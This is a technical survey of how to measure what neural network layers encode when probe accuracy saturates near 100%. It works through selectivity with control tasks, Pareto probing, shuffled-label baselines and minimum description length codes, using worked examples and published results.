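# Measuring representations when probe accuracy is at its ceiling: selectivity, description length, usable information, margins and calibration

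## What a probe measures and why its accuracy stops being informative

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they encode some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts the property well on held-out examples, researchers usually conclude that the network represents it. They also use probes to compare the layers of a network, the stages of its training, or different networks, which requires a score that differs between the things compared. On modern language models, the standard score, accuracy, is often too close to 100% to show these differences. Since 2019 researchers have proposed other measures, including selectivity, description length, usable information, scores normalised against a baseline, margins, tolerance to noise and calibration, though often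 to address problems other than this ceiling.

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, or vector, and outputs another, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A language model produces one vector at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of one), often with thousands of entries. To probe a layer, a researcher freezes the network, runs labelled examples through it, stores the layer's vectors and fits a classifier that predicts the labels from those vectors alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The comparison depends on fitting the probe without changing the network.

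A probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract information from a layer, not how much information the layer holds. Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before, so it can contain no more information about the label than the previous layer did. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error of a linear probe on held-out images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, because the information became easier to extract with depth.

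### Probes, data and scores

The simplest probe is linear. It computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*) for a representation *h*, where *A* is a matrix and *b* is a vector, both adjusted in training. *Ah* + *b* gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, a single score, *w·h* + *b*, is enough, and the predicted class depends on whether it is above or below zero. The boundary between the classes in the space of representations is flat. A multilayer probe adds one or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer it computes softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)), where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero, and its boundary can bend.

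A linear probe and a multilayer probe may have almost the same accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports 97.2% for a linear probe and 97.3% for a multilayer one when predicting parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. However, the paper's control tasks, which use random labels, showed that the multilayer probe was far better at memorising.

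Researchers fit the probe on one part of the labelled data, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. This split is necessary because modern representations have so many dimensions. In *d* dimensions, a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling of *d* + 1 points, unless the points are specially aligned. With 4,096-dimensional vectors and 4,000 training sentences, it can therefore fit even random labels perfectly.

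Three scores are common in the literature. Accuracy is the share of test items that the probe classifies correctly. Log-loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to each item's correct label. If that probability is 0.99, the item contributes 0.01; if it is 0.6, the item contributes 0.51, though both items count as correct. (These figures use natural logarithms; base 2 gives the same quantity in bits.) AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to two-class properties and does not depend on the decision threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

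Researchers usually train probes on log-loss but mostly report accuracy. Alain and Bengio already trained their probes with cross-entropy and reported classification error, arguing that error is often what matters in the end.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the score as a function of the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the probe's labelled data. Researchers normally draw conclusions about the network alone. Belinkov also asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, and what to compare it with. A score of 99.8 is high, but if every layer gets it, deciding what to compare it with is no easier.

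### Two layers that accuracy cannot tell apart

Suppose we probe two layers, A and B, for a property with two classes. A representation has many dimensions, but a linear probe projects them onto one direction, so only positions along that direction matter here. In both layers, let each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The class means are 6 standard deviations apart in layer A and 8 in layer B. Layer B separates the classes better, and a useful measure should reflect that.

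If the means are a distance *d* apart, the best boundary lies halfway between them, so the probe misclassifies an item only if the item lies more than *d*/2 from its own mean towards the other. Accuracy is therefore Φ(*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below *x*. Layer A scores Φ(3) = 0.9987 and layer B scores Φ(4) = 0.99997. On 500 test items, the expected number of errors is about 0.7 for layer A and 0.02 for layer B. If the test items are independent draws, there is about a 50% chance that both layers score 500 out of 500.

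| Distance between class means | Accuracy | Expected errors in 500 items | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.841 | 79 | 0.921 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 11 | 0.998 |
| 6 (layer A) | 0.9987 | 0.7 | 0.99999 |
| 8 (layer B) | 0.99997 | 0.02 | 0.99999999 |

Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each point falls. Widening the gap between the classes from 2 to 3 standard deviations moves many points to the correct side and raises accuracy by 9 percentage points. Widening it from 6 to 7 moves the points just as far but raises accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, because nearly all of them were already on the correct side.

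AUROC saturates even sooner than accuracy, so switching to it makes the ceiling problem worse. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean *d* and variance 2, because the two unit variances add, so AUROC equals Φ(*d*/√2). For layer A that is 0.99999, and the shortfall from 1 is about 120 times smaller than the layer's error rate. For layer B the shortfall is below one in a hundred million.

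Sampling error can then explain the small differences that remain. An accuracy *p* measured on *n* items has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an accuracy of 0.99 on 500 items this is 0.0044, so the range within two standard errors is 0.981 to 0.999. Even a layer with 5 errors in 500 does not differ significantly from a layer with none at the conventional 5% level, because if the layers were equally good, all five errors would fall on the same layer one time in sixteen. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 500 items is compatible with any true accuracy above 0.994 and so, in the Gaussian example, with any distance between the means above about 5.

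A larger test set helps up to a point. The expected accuracy gap between layers A and B reaches two standard errors with roughly 3,200 test items, but the gap between a distance of 8 and one of 10 requires about 130,000. Labels are also rarely perfect. If a random 1% of the test labels are wrong, layer A scores 0.9887 and layer B 0.9900, and no layer can be expected to exceed 0.99.

Accuracy also flattens on real activations, which are not exactly Gaussian. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 checkpoints (copies of the network saved at intervals during training) of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The probes had to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones that differed in a single word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted". Mean accuracy over the 16 layers was 0.586 before training, 0.731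 after 1,000 steps, 0.942 after 4,000 and 0.953 after 36,000. A researcher who saw only these accuracies would conclude that the model's representation of the property barely changed over the last 32,000 steps, and could not tell whether that was true. On OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for program code, Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found a median accuracy of 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint.

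However, accuracy can level off well below its maximum. Reblitz-Richardson's probe for grammatical well-formedness levelled off at about 0.77, and the limit may come from the network or the probe.

### Untrained networks score high as well

Another problem with high accuracy is that a probe can reach it on an untrained network. In 2016, Alain and Bengio found that the randomly initialised layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits cut a probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

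Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, studied the effect in LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. They trained some on translation, language modelling and other tasks, left others with random weights, and fitted multilayer probes to predict part-of-speech tags. With all the labelled data, accuracy was 93.8% for the best layer of an untrained network, 97.0% for the best trained network, and 89.9% for a baseline that gives every word its most frequent tag. With 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network fell to 74.5%, below the baseline's 81.8%, while the best trained network still reached 94.8%.

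They attributed the result to memorisation. A random LSTM mixes neighbouring words into each vector but leaves them identifiable, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which configurations of words go with which tags. To check this, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words themselves, and the untrained networks beat all the trained ones.

A year later, Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, combined pretrained word vectors into sentence vectors using random projections, random LSTMs and echo state networks, a kind of recurrent network with fixed random weights. Over ten standard tasks, the best random method scored an average of 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on a large annotated corpus. It beat SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, by 0.4 points, though SkipThought used older word vectors.

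The gap between random and trained encoders depended on the property. A random projection scored 97.1% at recognising which of 1,000 words occurs in a sentence, compared with 93.5% for InferSent. The best random method scored 62.9% at detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, compared with 69.4% for SkipThought. Wieting and Kiela cite Thomas Cover's 1965 result that a nonlinear projection into a high-dimensional space makes classes more likely to be linearly separable. Some of a linear probe's success therefore comes from the width of the representation. But these experiments randomised only the way words were combined. The word vectors were trained, and much of the performance came from them.

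Both studies predate the dominance of transformers, the architecture of today's language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the comparison on BERT, a transformer from 2018, and turns it into a significance test. For each layer, it compares the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on 100 copies with fresh random weights. To get the p-value, it adds one to the number of copies that do at least as well as the trained network, then divides by 101. When probes classified the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 sentences, every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The paper adds that the other layers still contain the information, since much of it is available in the vectors for individual tokens and survives passage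 through random layers. A random-encoder baseline therefore isolates what training added, which is often what a researcher wants to know, but failing to beat it does not show that the property is absent.

Near the ceiling, this baseline leaves little room to measure what training contributed. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, probes trained on the full data scored 93.8 on the untrained network and 97.0 on the trained one, a gap of 3.2 points. With 1% of the probe training data, the gap was 20 points, although the networks were the same. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites the random-encoder results as one reason a raw probe score has no fixed meaning.

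Any measure that might replace accuracy should therefore meet two conditions. It should still vary enough at the ceiling to distinguish layer A from layer B on a test set of realistic size, and that variation should come from the representation rather than from the probe, the labelled data or the scale of the activations. The average distance of a point from the boundary meets the first condition but not the second. It is 3 in layer A and 4 in layer B, a difference that a few hundred items show clearly. But doubling every activation in layer A raises its average distance to 6 without changing how much its classes overlap.

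## Control tasks and selectivity

Zhang and Bowman attributed the high scores of untrained networks to probes that memorise which words go with which tags. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. A control task uses the same inputs and label set as the real task but assigns the labels at random. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Researchers have since used selectivity to compare layers and models as well as probes.

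### How to build a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the researcher draws one random tag for each word type (a vocabulary entry, such as "run") and gives that tag to all its tokens (its occurrences in the text). If "run" draws "adverb", every "run" in the training and test sets is labelled an adverb, whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang drew from 45 tags in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, so common tags stayed common. The researcher then trains a new probe of the same design on the same representations with these labels, and subtracts its test accuracy from that of the original probe.

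In a control task, one word's tag can't be predicted from another's, so rules of grammar or spelling don't help. The probe can only identify the word from its vector and recall the tag that went with it in training. For a word that never occurred in training, it can do no better than guess the most frequent tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact maximum accuracy as 1 − *u*(1 − *m*), where *u* is the share of test tokens whose type is missing from the training set and *m* is the share of the most frequent tag. With *u* at 3% and *m* at 13%, the maximum is 97.4%. A lookup table with no learned parameters reaches it.

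The random rule depends on the task. In dependency edge prediction, the probe predicts each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree, so the labels are positions in the sentence. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence.

### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

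Hewitt and Liang's main results come from the first layer of ELMo. The multilayer probes in the table have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless stated otherwise. A bilinear probe extends the linear probe to pairs of words.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, multilayer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
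| Parts of speech, multilayer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, multilayer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, multilayer with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The small gain on the real task may therefore come from the probe's greater capacity rather than from the representation.

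Selectivity can also be negative. On dependency edges, the multilayer probe did slightly better on the control task than on the real one. Once the probe has identified a word, the control task requires only one of three simple position rules, whereas the real task depends on how the words in the sentence relate. Selectivity values from different tasks are therefore not comparable.

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting probes. Shrinking the hidden layer and using the right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, both worked well. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech but lowered accuracy on the real task too much for dependency edges. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it did not reliably help multilayer probes. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the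 selectivity of the multilayer part-of-speech probe from 4.5 to 4.1, but raised the bilinear edge probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Early stopping made little difference on parts of speech but some on edges.

Pimentel and colleagues object to selecting probes this way. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to prefer a probe that is bad at it. Control tasks also remove ambiguity by giving each word type a single label, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions instead, which remove context from the representation without changing the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two approaches have very similar estimation errors if both use log-loss, so they may select similar probes in practice.

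The two groups also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plurals. Their linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the multilayer probe combined features in ways that misrepresent the network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe is less misleading because it makes fewer errors overall.

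This dispute is about which probe to choose for a fixed representation. If two probes have the same accuracy on the real task, the one with lower accuracy on the control task has less capacity to memorise words, so it is reasonable to prefer it. Comparing two representations with the same probe is a separate question.

### Selectivity when accuracy is at its ceiling

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on layer 1 (97.2) than on layer 2 (96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that the probe there relies on it more. On an untrained network built on the same word vectors, the probe scored 96.3, almost the same as on layer 2, but its selectivity was only 20.6. They infer that the probe on layer 2 uses something that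 training produced.

The inference assumes that the part-of-speech probe read word identity from the layer, but control accuracy shows only that a probe could do so. The reversal also does not occur in every case. On dependency edges, the bilinear probe was both more accurate on layer 1 (89.7 against 84.5) and slightly more selective there (6.7 against 6.2).

If *R* is real accuracy and *C* is control accuracy, the difference in selectivity between layers 2 and 1 is (*R*₂ − *R*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁). For parts of speech, *R* fell by 0.6 points and *C* fell by 6.0, from 71.2 to 65.2, which gives the gain of 5.4. At the ceiling, the real accuracies are equal, so only the difference in control accuracy remains. The control labels are random, and their number and frequencies come from the real task, which is the same for both layers. The difference in control accuracy therefore depends on how easily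 the probe can tell words apart in each layer.

The class means in layers A and B from the previous section are 6 and 8 standard deviations apart, respectively. If word identity is equally easy to read from both layers, their control accuracies are equal, so their selectivities differ by 0.1 points, just as their accuracies do. If we then add coordinates to layer B that hold a one-hot encoding of the word type, a probe for the property can ignore them and separate the classes along the same direction as before. But control accuracy rises towards its cap, so layer B's selectivity falls below layer A's, and ranking the layers by selectivity puts A first even though B separates the classes better.

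Published results let us check whether this happens in real networks. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and built control tasks from word types as Hewitt and Liang did. They also probed for the lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), which separately measures how easily a probe can identify the word. If selectivity at the ceiling mostly reflects word identity, control accuracy for inflection should rise and fall with lexeme accuracy.

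In Pythia-6.9B, control accuracy falls along with lexeme accuracy. Between a quarter of the way through the network and the last layer, accuracy on inflection fell from 98.2% to 95.3%, while selectivity rose from 34.7 to 48.4 points. Subtracting selectivity from inflection accuracy shows that control accuracy fell from 63.5% to 46.9%. Lexeme accuracy fell from 92.8% to 77.2%. Since both decline steadily with depth, the match could be a coincidence. Gemma-2-2B is a better test, because its lexeme accuracy falls, recovers and falls again. The table gives Li and Subramani's results for linear probes, with control accuracy calculated the same way.

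| Depth in Gemma-2-2B | Inflection accuracy | Selectivity | Control accuracy | Lexeme accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.6 | 13.1 | 80.5 | 94.4 |
| 25% | 97.4 | 46.6 | 50.8 | 81.7 |
| 50% | 96.3 | 56.5 | 39.8 | 69.4 |
| 75% | 97.2 | 46.4 | 50.8 | 79.2 |
| 100% | 94.8 | 51.2 | 43.6 | 72.8 |

Control accuracy falls, rises and falls again along with lexeme accuracy. Selectivity is highest in the middle of the network, where lexeme accuracy is lowest, even though inflection accuracy is slightly lower there than at 25% or 75% depth. The peak in selectivity therefore does not show that the middle layer represents inflection best.

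For some properties, selectivity is close to zero whatever the representation. On Chinese text, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B predicted the lexeme with 98.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 0.000. Chinese words hardly change form, so the lexeme is almost always a fixed function of the word. The task therefore has the same structure as its control task, and a probe that does well on one will do well on the other. Li and Subramani, however, take near-zero selectivity for lexemes to mean that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy.

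Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the same part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Control accuracy was lower on the random copy, falling from 69.6% to 45.7% for a multilayer probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe.

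A third method used no separate probe and instead tuned a prefix to the input so that the model itself produced the tag. On the random network it reached 13.1% on the real task, while always guessing the most frequent tag would score 12.6%, so it learned very little on its own. Yet on the trained network it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the multilayer probe and 40.8 for the linear one.

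The same problem affects comparisons over training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 properties across 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models and dated each one to the point where its selectivity rose fastest. Selectivity can rise because the probe decodes the property better or because it decodes word identity worse. Li and Subramani found that word identity became harder to decode during training in OLMo-2-7B, where lexeme accuracy was lower at late checkpoints than at early ones, while inflection accuracy stayed flat. Plotting real and control accuracy separately would show which of the two changed.

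### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue that no single probe gives a fair comparison, and train many probes of varying complexity on each representation. They plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. The area under the frontier, up to a fixed maximum complexity, is the Pareto hypervolume. They recommend reporting the whole frontier alongside this number.

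They measured a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix (the number of independent directions it uses) or by its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). For multilayer probes, they measured how well the same design could fit shuffled labels. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffled labels token by token, so the same word could have different labels, and they scored the probe on its training set, so memorised examples counted towards its score.

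The results show why simplicity alone is a poor criterion. The simplest linear probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from one-hot vectors, which only identify the word, than from BERT. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors and fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector, beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a dictionary of each word's most frequent tag already scores 86% in English.

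They therefore switched to full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to recover the tree for a whole sentence. In English, with shuffled labels as the measure of complexity, the hypervolume was 0.79 for BERT and 0.75 for fastText on parts of speech, compared with 0.57 and 0.40 on parsing. Most of the improvement in separating the two came from using a task on which accuracy had not saturated.

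A frontier can still distinguish two representations with the same top accuracy if one of them needs a more complex probe to reach it. This may well happen with many classes, but it may not with two classes and a linear probe. The probe then uses a single direction, and shrinking its weights and bias together doesn't move the boundary. Layers A and B can therefore reach their full accuracies at any norm above zero, so their frontiers are flat and the hypervolume gives no information beyond accuracy. The nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the activations, because doubling them halves the weights needed for the same predictions.

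### Shuffled labels in studies of large language models

Probing studies still commonly use control tasks, but often in a form that measures something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, leaving out the requirement that every occurrence of a word share a label. Some studies keep that requirement. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each word in its part-of-speech data one random tag. Many others shuffle the labels across examples.

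If every example has its own random label, nothing the probe memorises in training helps it on new test examples. Held-out accuracy on these labels then stays near chance whatever the probe or representation, so subtracting it from real accuracy is like subtracting a constant. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probed 13 language models for a three-way label describing the state of the evidence in retrieved documents. Real accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, while accuracy with shuffled labels ranged only from 0.326 to 0.341, around the chance level of one third. Selectivity thus ranks the models almost exactly as accuracy does.

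When probe accuracy is at its ceiling, selectivity can fail to separate layers any better than accuracy does. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on networks that process synthetic sequences, and shuffled the labels of whole sequences as a control. On a task that tracks whether a count is odd or even, real accuracy was between 0.9997 and 1.000 and mean control accuracy was between 0.498 and 0.502, so selectivity was about 0.5 in every case.

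Several papers nonetheless treat chance-level control accuracy as evidence that the probe is selective. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) does so for BERT and a Llama model on five tasks, and *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) does so for a model that processes images and text. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual test a random answer letter and attributes any above-chance accuracy to the probe's capacity. But even a high-capacity probe would score near chance on held-out questions. Its capacity would show in its accuracy on the training set, which is where Pimentel and colleagues measured it.

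*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides the difference between task accuracy and control accuracy by control accuracy, and suggests 0.5 as an example of a high value. If control accuracy is at chance, a probe reaches 0.5 at 75% task accuracy with two classes, but at 15% with ten.

Shuffling labels across examples catches some errors, such as test examples that also appear in the training set. However, it breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the input, including features the researcher wants to rule out. Suppose true statements in a dataset are longer than false ones. A probe that uses only length will score well on the real labels and at chance on shuffled ones, so its selectivity will be high.

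Some recent studies therefore shuffle labels only among examples that share certain properties. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will yield the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which keeps position as informative as before. All 50 probes still had positive selectivity against this second control, and their AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same idea to word categories in Pythia-160M,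 shuffling labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length, vector norm and type.

Another approach is to train a classifier on only the suspect features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that sees only features of the prompt, such as length, keywords and the year it mentions. It calls this the control that probing studies most often omit. These baselines can be strong. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), position and wording both helped predict the type of reasoning step, though probes on hidden states did better. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a text-only classifier alongside shuffled labels, because shuffling does not measure how well the surface text predicts the label.

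Researchers can also keep the real labels and change the split between training and test data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, puts different words in the two sets and argues that a control task would then be pointless. The cap on control accuracy supports this, because if no test word occurs in training, *u* is 1 and the cap falls to *m*, the share of the most frequent label. Holding out words does not remove cues that words share, such as length, but other splits can target those. Reblitz-Richardson built pairs of sentences that shared a morally loaded verb and differed only in context, then tested probes on constructions missing from training. Accuracy was 0.85, which shows that the probes used more than individual words and is also low enough for differences between representations to appear.

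## How description length is computed

When every layer reaches the same accuracy on the real task, differences in selectivity come only from the control task. Description length replaces accuracy with the length, in bits, of the shortest message that conveys a dataset's labels to someone who already has the representations. This length includes the bits needed for the probe that encodes the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) brought the measure to probing, using two codes that *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) had applied to image classifiers. The message is short if the probe learns from few examples or works with roughly specified weights, so two layers with the same final accuracy can have different description lengths.

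### Sending labels with a probe

Suppose Alice has *n* representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, she can use the uniform code, which takes log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* classes. With two classes, 1,000 labels take 1,000 bits.

If Alice and Bob share a trained probe, she can give shorter codes to the labels that the probe considers likely. In an optimal code, an outcome with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A label therefore costs 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, 0.014 bits at 0.99 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. Alice cannot send a fraction of a bit, but she can encode the whole sequence together, which adds at most one bit to the total. The codelength for the dataset is

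*L* = −Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ),

where *h*ᵢ is a representation and *y*ᵢ its label. This is *n* times the log-loss in base 2, so a probe trained on log-loss already minimises the cost of the labels.

When accuracy is at its ceiling, the labels take very few bits to encode with the best possible probe. In layers A and B from the first section, where the class means are 6 and 8 standard deviations apart, that probe would encode 1,000 labels in about 5.6 and 0.13 bits respectively. Nearly all the remaining bits in the message are due to the probe itself.

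Alice's message must include a description of the probe, because Bob cannot train it himself without the labels. If the bits for the probe were not counted, she could hide the labels in its weights and send them in almost no counted bits, since a linear probe on wide representations can fit even random labels. A complete code rules this out. Blier and Ollivier show that if labels are uniformly random, the chance that any given code compresses them by more than 11 bits is below one in a thousand, however large the dataset.

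In the simplest complete code, Alice sends the weights and then the labels. At the usual 32 bits per weight, a linear probe with 4,096 weights and a bias takes 131,104 bits to send, 131 times as many as sending 1,000 binary labels without a probe. Both codes in common use avoid this overhead.

### The variational code

Most weights do not need 32 bits, because small changes to them barely affect the predictions. In the variational code, training determines how precisely to specify each weight. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior *α*, a probability distribution over the weights. Alice then fits a second distribution, *β*, to the labels. Usually, *β* is an independent Gaussian for each weight, and a narrow Gaussian means the weight needs a precise value.

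The cost follows from an argument known as bits-back. Let *m* be the number of weights and *ε* the rounding precision.

1. Alice draws weights *θ* from *β*. Instead of tossing coins to make the draw, she uses bits from some other message that Bob also needs. The draw uses up −log₂(*β*(*θ*)*ε*ᵐ) of them.
2. She sends *θ* with a code based on the prior, which costs −log₂(*α*(*θ*)*ε*ᵐ) bits.
3. She sends the labels with the probe that has these weights, at the cost of its log-loss.
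4. Bob now has the labels, so he can repeat Alice's fitting and obtain *β*. Knowing *β* and *θ*, he can work out which bits she used for the draw. He has received that part of the other message for free, so it comes off the bill.

The weights therefore cost log₂(*β*(*θ*)/*α*(*θ*)) bits, and the rounding precision cancels out. Averaging over the draws gives the variational codelength:

*L* = KL(*β* ‖ *α*) + E[−Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ, *θ*)].

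KL(*β* ‖ *α*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(*β*/*α*) over weights drawn from *β*. It measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior, and gives the number of bits needed to encode the probe. The second term, the expected log-loss, is the number of bits needed to encode the labels. Researchers train the probe to minimise the sum of the two terms. The negative of this sum is the evidence lower bound, the standard objective of variational inference.

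A weight takes no bits to encode if its distribution stays equal to the prior. Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. Voita (2020) explains that a probe that learns a simple rule has a short description because only a few of its weights need high precision. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing whole neurons, so training also prunes the probe and shows how large it needs to be. But the researcher has to replace the probe's layers and loss function to use this method.

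### The online code

In the online, or prequential, code, Alice sends no weights. She and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its initial weights, the training procedure, the random seed and the points *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *n* at which blocks of labels end. They then proceed as follows.

1. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels with the uniform code, at log₂ *K* bits each.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on all the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure on the same data, so their probes are identical.
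3. Alice sends the next block of labels with this probe, at −log₂ *p* bits per label.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

If *θ*ₛ are the weights after training on the first *t*ₛ labels, the codelength is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ, *θ*ₛ),

where the inner sum runs over the labels in the block after *t*ₛ. Every label reaches Bob before either probe trains on it, so each term is a loss on unseen data. Memorising earlier labels shortens the message only if it helps to predict later ones.

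In Voita and Titov's schedule, the first block ends at 0.1% of the data, and the end point then roughly doubles with each block until the eleventh ends at 100%. These eleven blocks require ten probes, whose training sets add up to about 100% of the data, so training them all takes roughly as much computation as training one ordinary probe. The last probe trains on half the labels and encodes the other half.

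To compare datasets of different sizes, Voita and Titov report compression, which is the uniform codelength divided by the codelength with the probe, so higher is better. (Blier and Ollivier's "compression ratio" is the inverse, so lower is better.) Unequal class sizes inflate compression. If 95% of labels belong to one of two classes, a code based only on these frequencies needs 0.29 bits per label, for a compression of 3.5.

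*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) reports "space saving" instead, which is 1 minus the inverse of compression. This measure also has a ceiling, so raising compression from 50 to 100 halves the codelength but raises space saving only from 0.98 to 0.99.

### An example with 1,000 labels

Suppose two layers, C and D, have 1,000 binary labels each, and the blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000.

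| Labels | Training set | Layer C: bits per label | Layer C: total bits | Layer D: bits per label | Layer D: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none (uniform code) | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.15 | 30 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 401–1,000 | first 400 | 0.08 | 48 | 0.10 | 60 |
| All | | | 208 | | 340 |

The compression is 4.8 for layer C and 2.9 for layer D. Layer D's codelength is 132 bits longer, and 120 of those bits come from labels 101 to 400. By the last block the losses are almost equal, and probes trained on all 1,000 labels may well have the same accuracy. The codelengths differ because the probe on layer D needs more examples to reach a similar loss.

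The first block takes 100 bits with any representation, so compression cannot exceed 10 in this example. The general limit is *n*/*t*₁. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, so their limit is 1,000.

Blier and Ollivier estimate the probe's description length from the online code, as do Voita and Titov, although that code contains no weights. They train a final probe on all the data and subtract its log-loss on those data from the online codelength. If the final probes on layers C and D each encode the 1,000 labels in 50 bits, the estimated description length is 158 bits for the probe on C and 290 bits for the probe on D.

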